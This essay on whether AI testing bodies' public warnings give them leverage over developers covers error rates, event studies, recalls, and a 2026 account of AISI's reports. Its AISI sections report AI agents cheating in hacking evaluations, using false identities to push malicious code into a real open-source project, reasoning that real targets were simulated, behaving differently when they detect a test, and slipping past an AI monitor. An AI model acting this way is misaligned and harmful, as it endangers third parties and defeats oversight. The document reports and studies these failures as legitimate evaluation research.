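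Testing suspected models first also makes warnings more accurate. If 20 of 100 such models were dangerous, a single test would flag 16 of them and 8 harmless ones, so two-thirds of the warnings would be right.

A warning that is probably wrong may still be worth issuing. With one test, the body issues 9.5 wrong warnings for every 4 right ones, so warning does more good than harm if a right warning prevents at least 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong one causes. FDA's commissioner defended the green bean warning with similar reasoning, arguing that with botulism the agency sometimes has to act before the science is complete. The case for warning after one test is weaker if a second test would take only a few days and the model is not yet on sale.

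Requiring more evidence before issuing a warning reduces false warnings but can also reduce leverage. Suppose a warning would cost a developer $200 million. If the body issues a warning after one failed test, making a dangerous model safe lowers the chance of a warning from 80% to 10%, which is worth $140 million to the developer. If the model must fail two tests, the chance falls from 64% to 1%, which is worth $126 million. The body would regain the lost leverage if customers trusted its warnings more and the developer's loss from a warning rose by about 11%.

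### How tests of AI models go wrong

Nobody knows the real error rates for tests of dangerous AI abilities, and several problems could make them worse than in this example.

Testers have to draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They try different prompts, give the model tools and let it make many attempts. If they do this badly, a dangerous model looks harmless. Suppose weak elicitation cuts the share of dangerous models the test catches from 80% to 40%, while false alarms stay the same. The body flags only 2 of the 5 dangerous models, and 17% of its warnings are right. Two teams that use the same prompts and tools will probably miss the same models.

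A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave leading models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have rated the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A test could miss a danger if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. It can also exaggerate the danger if the model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and does something it would not do for a real customer.

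Testers may examine a different model from the one people use. Developers supply versions with reduced safeguards, which make it easier to find out what a model can do because refusals no longer hide its abilities. But a warning based on such a version might describe a product that nobody can buy. Developers also change models after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, so a test of that version would have been out of date within the week.

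A test result can be accurate without showing that a model is unusually dangerous. Anthropic made that objection to the June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5. If the company was right, the government had overstated the risk, much as Flemming did with cranberries. A testing body can check for this by running the same test on competing models before it names one. It should state the version, the date and whether the safeguards were on, and test again when the developer says it has fixed the problem. If the developer has since ended the body's access, the body can retest only the version on sale, and a refusal from that version would not show whether the dangerous ability was gone or only hidden.

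## What warnings have cost the firms they named

The drops in share price at Peloton and the maker of Zicam are well known partly because they were so large. Economists use event studies to estimate what a firm typically loses, comparing how its shares moved around an announcement with how they would normally have moved.

### How an event study works

A reputational penalty is a firm's loss from an announcement beyond fines, compensation and the cost of repair. Researchers estimate it in three steps:

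1. **Expected return.** They use the firm's past share prices, often from most of the previous year, to estimate how its shares move with the market. The usual formula is expected return = α + β × market return, where β measures how strongly the shares follow the market and α is the part of their return that does not depend on it.
2. **Abnormal return.** They subtract the expected return from the actual one and add up the differences over the few days around the announcement.
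3. **Subtraction.** They convert the abnormal return into money and take away fines, compensation and repair costs.

Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. A regulator warns about its product, and over three days the market falls by 1% and the firm's shares by 4.2%. The shares would have fallen by 1.2% anyway, so the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $300 million. If the firm must pay a $20 million fine, $30 million in compensation and $50 million for repairs, the remaining $200 million, or 2% of its value, is the reputational penalty.

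The remainder may reflect more than lost reputation, since investors may also expect lawsuits, stricter regulation, or the end of a profitable but improper line of business. But for a body that cannot impose fines, the remainder is close to the loss that gives it leverage, because a firm would pay a fine whether or not anyone publicised it.

One firm's result is weak evidence of a warning's effect, because share prices move for many reasons. If a firm's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points a day, it varies by about 3.5 points over three days, so a 3% fall could easily be chance. The average across 40 unrelated firms would typically vary by only about 0.55 points over the same period, so an average fall of 3% would be very unlikely to be chance.

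Event studies also understate the loss if investors partly expected the announcement. If they had given it a probability of q, and it costs the firm C, the firm's market value falls by only (1 − q) × C on the day. In the example above, if investors had thought a warning 40% likely, the $300 million fall would imply a full cost of $500 million.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), made event studies unusually easy because it generally announced a case only once, after deciding it, and stated the fine and any compensation at the same time. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 announcements by the FSA and the London Stock Exchange from 2001 to 2011. They removed cases against individuals and unlisted firms, cases that had leaked,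 and cases in which other news could have moved the share price, which left 40.

They then divided the 40 cases by victim. In 26, the firm had wronged customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or disclosing bad news late. In the other 14, the victims were third parties, people who did not trade with the firm. These cases included banks with weak checks against money laundering. The results, as a percentage of the firm's market value, were:

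| Who was wronged | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 2.31 |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24 | 0.19 | none | none (a gain of 0.43) |
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.41 |

The average reputational penalty was about nine times the fine, or five times the fine and compensation combined. A 1.41% loss would be about £270 million for a firm of the sample's median size, £19.1 billion, though larger firms tended to lose a smaller share of their value.

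Firms that had wronged third parties lost nothing measurable, even though their fines were larger relative to their value. The usual explanation is that reputation matters to the people who deal with a firm. A customer who learns that a bank mis-sold mortgages will worry about his own mortgage, but the bank's failure to check where somebody else's money came from gives him less reason to leave.

The third-party result is imprecise because it rests on only 14 cases. The reported statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 3%, so a modest penalty could have gone undetected. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and it persisted when Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had removed. In the largest sample, of 80 cases, the average fall for all firms shrank to 0.92%.

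These announcements were also final findings, and most came with a fine. Provisional accusations, such as the warning notice statements the FCA now publishes, might cost a firm less because investors know the accusations may not be upheld, or more because nobody yet knows how large the fine will be.

The three researchers concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties, since the market does not punish those wrongs. A body that can only publish warnings cannot impose such penalties.

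Research on other kinds of misconduct fits the same pattern. In *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied US firms that had misstated their accounts, which wrongs investors directly. Reputational loss made up about two-thirds of the fall in the firms' value and was over 7.5 times the legal penalties. The estimate of reputational loss excludes the amount by which false accounts had inflated the share price, because that value had never existed.

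Pollution mostly harms people who don't trade with the polluter. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that violators lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but the loss was similar in size to the legal penalties. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured stock returns over two days around the first press report, but could find the fine for only 148 of the violations.

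*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent data. The falls in value were smaller, and again there was no significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check, but it shows that the finding was not limited to the 1980s and 1990s. Publicity about pollution seems to cost a firm money mainly because investors learn from it that a legal penalty is coming.

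### Recalls of cars and drugs

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that car and drug recalls cost manufacturers more than the direct expense of the recall, as expected for products whose defects can injure the buyer. The share prices of competing manufacturers also fell, which suggests that buyers became wary of the whole industry.

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) replied with a reexamination of the car recalls. Carmakers issue so many recalls that the days studied for one often include another, and a researcher may then attribute the effect of both to each. They corrected the classification of some recalls and kept only those that did not overlap. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis, compares the two studies and adds a larger sample:

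| Study | Car recalls | Average abnormal return over 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, from 1975 to 1981 | −2.48% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29, from the same period | −0.31% (could be chance) |
| Stephan | 201, from 1980 to 2016 | +0.3% (could be chance) |

The reply also found no effect on competitors. Since it dealt with cars, it leaves the result for drugs standing.

An average near zero can still include some large losses. Stephan found that 26 recalls had a statistically significant effect over a five-day window, compared with about ten expected by chance at a 5% threshold. Each recall he studied covered at least 250,000 vehicles, so small recalls do not explain the weak average. He suggests that investors now expect recalls and have already allowed for them in the share price.

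Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, started with 147 major recalls by four American carmakers. To try to exclude recalls that investors had expected, they kept only the 91 that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at in the previous year. Share prices fell but recovered most of the loss about a week later. The lasting losses were largely confined to Chrysler, which was financially vulnerable at the time, and to 1977–78, when the safety regulator was especially active.

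Researchers have also asked whether managers notice these losses. An engineer sees only a few recalls in a career, and the company's shares may rise after some of them. One Ford finance officer stopped trusting the share price as a guide after it fell on the day the company was acquitted over its Pinto car and rose after a quarterly loss was reported. Researchers can find an average loss across dozens of firms even if no manager has ever noticed one, but a regulator gains no leverage from a loss that managers do not foresee.

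Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, is more optimistic about the market's power. In his model, a recall lowers a firm's value and the price it can charge, and both then recover until the next defect. He estimates that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value, but this estimate relies on disputed measurements of how share prices reacted to recalls.

*Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) studies how a manufacturer's large recall affects its suppliers' shareholders. If suppliers lose money too, they have a reason to press the manufacturer for a repair, and that pressure would not appear in the manufacturer's share price.

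### Whether the named firm improves

A firm's loss of value does not prove that it behaves better afterwards, since it may spend money on lawyers and advertising instead of fixing the product. In a review of recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that scholars have interpreted a recall as a sign of short-sighted management, as evidence that a firm has learned from its mistakes, or as evidence that it has not.

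The best-known evidence on how public disclosure affects firms' conduct comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade, from A to C, where customers could see it. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that hygiene scores rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

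*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) challenged the last of these findings with more data. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. The paper found the same apparent improvement in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

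This weakens the evidence for a health benefit more than the evidence that restaurants responded. But without a fall in illness, the higher scores are weaker evidence that restaurants responded, because inspectors may have become more generous once a single point could decide whether a restaurant kept its A. Grading also covers every restaurant, good or bad, so it cannot show the effect of a warning about just one.

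Publicity can also lead firms to delay recalls. University of Notre Dame research, described in Roddel's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (2021), found that one carmaker's recall prompts a cluster of recalls by competitors. According to *Study*, a trade-press summary in Ratchet+Wrench, 73% of 3,117 recalls from 1966 to 2013 came in clusters, which lasted 34 days on average. The share price of the carmaker that went first fell 67% more than those of the carmakers that followed, so a firm can avoid about two-fifths of the penalty by waiting for a competitor to go first.

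Some clustering may be innocent, since carmakers share suppliers and may discover a defect at about the same time. But if even part of it is deliberate, drivers are keeping dangerous cars longer because carmakers fear bad publicity. A regulator could reduce the incentive to wait by giving credit to the first firm to report a hazard.

### What other firms learn from the announcement

The strongest evidence that publicity changes conduct concerns firms that the regulator did not name. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers with penalties above a cutoff, generally about $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below that cutoff. The two groups should be similar except that OSHA publicised one of them.

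After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers mainly worried about how their own workers would react, for instance by demanding higher pay or organising.

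The comparison around the cutoff is far more convincing than a simple before-and-after study, because its result cannot be explained by OSHA having picked firms that were about to improve. However, the figure of 210 inspections depends on how much an ordinary inspection achieves. If inspections deter neighbouring employers very little, even a modest effect of publicity will equal the effect of many inspections.

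The fear of publicity is also hard to separate from the fear of a fine. An employer who reads that a nearby factory must pay $45,000 learns that inspectors are active in the area and could visit him next. OSHA had the power to fine all the workplaces that improved. The same press release from a body with no power to punish might get a smaller response.

### Why published cases may exaggerate the loss

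Event studies can measure only the announcements that agencies make. An agency with limited staff and a reputation to protect will usually publicise cases with strong evidence and serious harm. Suppose it has ten findings and publishes the three worst, each of which costs the firm 5% of its value. If the other seven would have cost 1% each, the average for all ten is 2.2%, but an event study of the published cases would give an average of 5%. An agency that began publishing weaker findings because of that study would see firms lose less than it expected.

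Armour and colleagues see a sign of this in research on lawsuits, where a study with a large sample found smaller reputational losses than earlier work. They suggest the larger study included less serious cases. Their own sample avoids one form of selection, because the FSA published a final notice even when a firm settled. But it contains only cases the regulator chose to pursue, and only firms with listed shares.

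Selection can also understate losses, because the firms with the most to lose will usually give in privately and never appear in the data. Which bias is larger probably depends on how the agency works. If a regulator negotiates first and publishes only after a firm refuses, the data will omit many of the largest potential losses, while if it publishes without notice, the bias comes mainly from its choice of the strongest cases.

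Johnson's comparison largely avoids the problem because a fixed cutoff determined which firms were publicised. His result therefore applies to violations near the cutoff, and a press release about a fatal explosion could have a quite different effect.

### What carries over to AI developers

Much of the harm people fear from AI models would fall on third parties. For example, a criminal could use a model to break into the network of a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer. The British financial cases and the pollution studies suggest that investors would barely react to a warning about this kind of harm unless they expected a legal penalty.

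An AI developer's customers can also be victims of its models. A bank that pays for a coding assistant could suffer an attack planned with the same model. Cancelling the contract would not protect the bank, because the attacker could keep using the model, whereas someone who stops using a dangerous treadmill is immediately safer. The bank might still cancel for other reasons, such as pressure from its own regulator or disgust at the developer's carelessness.

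The objection is much stronger when the model endangers the people who use it. If a testing body finds that an AI agent sometimes deletes a client's files or leaks them to outsiders, every business customer has a direct reason to leave. A body that relies on publicity should expect such a finding to give it more leverage than a finding about misuse by strangers, even if the misuse could do far more damage.

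A warning that a model helps people make weapons could also hurt the firm financially, even though the harm falls on third parties, because legislators or ministers may restrict the model. Investors would account for that risk immediately. The past cases also involved fairly ordinary misconduct. Nobody has run an event study of a government warning that a product might contribute to mass casualties, and customers might respond to one less calmly than they did to a bank's late paperwork.

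It is also hard to use share prices to measure what warnings cost AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew into very large companies without publicly traded shares, so researchers had no share price from which to measure their losses, and their managers faced no embarrassing public fall in price. Other developers belong to listed companies so large that a loss would be hard to see. For a company worth $3 trillion, an ordinary daily movement of 1.5% is $45 billion, which would hide a $5 billion loss from a warning.

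Private companies still have investors, though, and some of these companies plan to list their shares, which would make them more sensitive to bad news. Suppose a developer valued at $500 billion plans to raise $25 billion by selling new shares. A warning that lowered the share price by 2% would cost it $500 million. A testing body may therefore have the most leverage in the weeks before a listing, but that may also be when the developer has the most reason to accuse it of political motives. Even without a listing, employees paid in shares and investors in the next funding round would care about the warning.

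A warning differs most from a car recall when it concerns what a model can do. No driver wants faulty brakes, but many companies want a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. If a warning brought in $300 million of new business and drove away $200 million, an event study would record only the net gain of $100 million. An unchanged share price could mean either that nobody cared or that the gains and losses cancelled out.

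This worry is easy to exaggerate, because developers already advertise their models' abilities and publish test scores. Buyers who follow the field will already know that a model is powerful, so most of what they learn from a warning may be about the danger. Unlike a finding about a model's abilities, a finding that its safeguards fail shows customers that the developer did poor work, as a recall does.

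The effect on competitors may be the easiest to reproduce. After a warning about one model, other developers might check their own models for the same weakness before release, even if the named firm lost no customers. There are far fewer large AI developers than workplaces, so one announcement could reach nearly all of them. But the employers in Johnson's study knew that OSHA could inspect them without asking, whereas a competing developer that disliked the warning could refuse to share its next unreleased model.

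## What AI testing bodies have published and what followed

AISI and its American counterpart were publishing test results on named AI models by November 2024, when they reported jointly on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed a month later, according to AISI's list of posts. In 2026 AISI published a series of increasingly uncomfortable findings, while US officials told the American centre to stop publishing.

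### Four British reports

AISI's main publications of 2026 on the models in this dispute were:

| Published | Subject | Had the developer released the model when AISI tested it? | Developer's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | No, AISI had early access | Anthropic had already described the model as dangerous |
| 4 August | Incident involving Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, to selected customers | Both companies made short statements |
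| 28 September | GPT-6 Astra | No, AISI tested it before release | OpenAI had described outside test results in its own safety document |
| 23 October | Follow-up on Mythos 5 | Yes | Anthropic carried out its own analysis |

In all four cases, the developer had announced or released the model before AISI published. None was a public warning issued before a product went on sale, when a developer has the most to gain from a quick fix.

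It is less clear whether the developers approved what AISI published, since its posts from April and August do not mention approval. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that some outside testers could publish independently after the company had reviewed the text and perhaps removed passages, while in other cases the company published its own summary. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to let the non-profit evaluator METR publish a report based on confidential information without needing their approval.

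### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a limited group of organisations. AISI had received it early, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and tested the model's hacking ability in two ways.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from two tests. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.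 Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

AISI cautioned that the simulated networks had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial systems.

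A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

The April report was a public risk warning. In it, AISI advised organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, but did not ask Anthropic to change anything.

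Anthropic would have had little reason to resist, because it had already restricted access to the model and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, according to a review of the evidence by Epoch AI, a research group. AISI's results partly answered them, so the report probably did Anthropic's reputation more good than harm. The report is not evidence of leverage, because Anthropic limited access before AISI published it.

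### The August incident report

On 21 July AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes cheated in its hacking evaluations. It defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

A week later AISI discovered that one of its own tests had reached the outside world. Staff had given AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, a hacking challenge on a simulated network. They had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. The evaluation team then found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a real, public software project, using false identities to press a volunteer to accept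 it. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI published its account on 4 August, a date that Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) confirms. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations:

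| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages do not measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, or even how the models compare with each other. The runs were not independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. AISI had also written the task incorrectly in some runs, which made it appear to the agent that the task was impossible within the rules. AISI acknowledged this, but noted that agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

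AISI stressed that customers could not buy the models in the configurations it had tested. That is some reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol, but less about Mythos 5, because Anthropic supplies that model to invited customers without the safety filters it builds into Fable 5, the public version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Both companies gave statements to the press that did not dispute the facts but shifted attention from the models to the testers. OpenAI's spokesperson told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic's spokesperson called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments.

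The developers had a point, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to saying the agents had "gone rogue" when people had built them to find weaknesses and then asked them to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluator Apollo Research, was more worried about the models. He saw similar behaviour in models from several developers, each with a strong commercial reason to prevent it, and took this as a sign that the behaviour is hard to fix. He also thought AISI was right to disclose the incident.

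A testing body is easier to believe when it admits its own mistakes, but the developer can then cite those mistakes in response to its findings. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests, which made that response harder to rebut.

The clearest changes after the report were at AISI. It promised live monitoring of its tests and tighter controls on internet access. It said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of the incident, though they had not yet agreed on its scope. By the time of iTnews' article, AISI had searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes. The wider British government mostly offered advice. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, called for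 strong safeguards and real-time oversight of AI from the outset.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its own account of how it tested the model and what it found. The card describes outside evaluations in which Astra invented false identities and used them to attempt simulated attacks on volunteers who maintain public software. OpenAI left these findings out of its launch announcement, according to the security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

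AISI published its own findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. In simulations, which put nobody outside AISI at risk, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks target software that other people rely on.

OpenAI had given customers a very different impression. By its own measurements, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Its safety overview described Astra as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because a model might keep to its assigned target in one kind of test and attack a third party's software in another, where that offers a way to finish the task. But a business that read only the launch announcement would have had no reason to suspect that the results depended on the test.

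On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card and said more about the limits of its safety tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI's publicity is unlikely to have prompted the change, because its post came out almost three weeks later. AISI may have raised the issue privately, but that would not be evidence that public warnings influence firms.

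The Astra case shows how a developer can reduce the impact of a bad result without suppressing it. Early customers could find the outside testers' results only by reading the system card, a long technical document. By the time AISI published a post with the finding in its headline, the press had stopped covering the launch.

### The follow-up on Mythos 5

AISI spent part of the autumn investigating why Mythos 5 had attacked a real project. Its researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

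The Indian Express (2026) reported that the edits made no difference to how often the model attacked. Mythos 5 sometimes agreed that an attack would do harm and then carried it out anyway. It often justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI described this as motivated reasoning, because honest confusion should produce some errors in both directions.

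A more innocent explanation for some of the pattern is that a model with a strong expectation of being tested will mostly err by taking real situations for tests. Most hacking challenges that a model encounters in testing are simulations, and AISI's replays presumably were too. This explanation is a weaker excuse for the runs in which the model had accepted that an attack would be harmful. AISI found similar behaviour in Astra, but cautioned that it had studied only hacking evaluations and that a model's written reasoning does not fully show what caused its actions.

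Anthropic assessed the records of the August incident, as it had earlier said it planned to. The company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It also acknowledged that one of its AI-based monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look acceptable. Both statements can be true if other monitors would have caught it. Anthropic accepted that the underlying failures might extend beyond hacking.

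This was the fullest reply a developer gave to any of the four reports. Anthropic's investigation was a useful step, but it did not by itself change the product, and customers still could not tell whether the company had trained the behaviour out of later models.

### Why AISI lost access to some models

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic supplied the model only to US organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to US and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

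The dispute widened on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official explained that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation before his article appeared.

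In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest model. He did not name the others, so his statement does not show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish AISI for its August report. The timing is consistent with this, since the company withheld the model about four weeks after AISI attributed 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions to an Anthropic model. A company that wanted to punish a tester would also have good reasons not to say so in public.

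The rest of the evidence points the other way:

- Anthropic did not single out AISI. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.
- AISI had named OpenAI's model in the same incident report, yet it tested Astra at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1.
- The later request reportedly came from the US government and covered both companies.
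- The US government had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June, well before the incident report.
- Anthropic studied the August incident itself and commented on AISI's findings in October, which is not how a company behaves when it has cut off contact.

The official's account of a policy covering every new model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos Preview in April and its testing of Astra before release, unless US testers had finished with those two models first. Neither Kelly nor Jones reports anyone citing AISI's publications as a reason for withholding a model. US control over who sees American models first is the better-supported explanation, but most of the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources.

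This matters to a testing body deciding whether to publish, even if publication had nothing to do with the dispute. AISI can lose access because a developer is annoyed with it or because a foreign government intervenes for its own reasons, and staying silent would protect it only against the developer. Narayan admitted the weakness when he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI still published the Astra findings while its access was in doubt, four days after Politico's report.

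### Why the American centre stopped publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had directed the American centre, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports while they implemented the president's executive order on voluntary testing. One of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. His office also reportedly asked developers in September to hold models back from AISI.

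The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and during an argument about who should test the models. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing the results inside government. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, had called for a stronger CAISI a week before.

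CAISI's name appeared on at least one public evaluation after that. In July AISI posted a joint preliminary assessment that concluded the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models at hacking. The pause may not have covered joint work or foreign models, or officials may have made an exception.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is also an easier subject because its developer publishes the model's files for download, so testers do not need the developer's permission and cannot lose access by offending it. The finding was also convenient for US developers. AISI's finding about two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, was less convenient. They performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. A testing body that publishes only about foreign models has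 no leverage over the companies whose unreleased models it examines.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. The administration later renamed the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

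The centre was in a poor position to resist. In April the administration had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was running it as acting director, with a budget about an eighth the size of AISI's. Critics feared that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

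These hopes and fears could both prove right, because a better-funded centre could run more tests and publish none of the results. The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Car buyers can use those results whatever the White House thinks of a manufacturer. After June 2026, an American developer had little reason to expect the centre to publish a bad test result. The developer could still fear that officials with legal power would see the result, but the public cannot check whether those officials apply that pressure fairly.

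### How often developers respond to published findings

On 18 November 2026 Stephen Casper and three co-authors published a much broader count of what happens after a bad result. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers narrowed them down in stages:

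| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about advanced models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that also met their criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate, publicly documented company response | 154 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it rested on evidence and pointed to a possible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This was sensible because a company cannot easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy treats as serious. The researchers still had to judge which findings qualified.

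They also set a demanding standard for a response. The company had to make a specific change proportionate to the risk, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the change publicly and explicitly attribute it. By this standard, companies had documented responses to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%.

Companies may have acted on some of that 86% of findings without saying so publicly. A developer may fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers to customers who still use the old version. It may credit its own engineers, or include the fix in a new model without listing every problem it solved. Models are also often tested, fixed and retested before release, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a tester reports a flaw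 privately and the developer fixes it before launch, the public may never see a notice connecting the fix to the report.

The 14% is the share of findings that companies acted on multiplied by the share of those actions that they documented and attributed. Very different combinations give the same result:

| Findings that companies acted on | Share of those actions they documented and attributed |
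|---|---|
| 25 of 179 (14%) | 100% |
| 90 of 179 (50%) | 28% |
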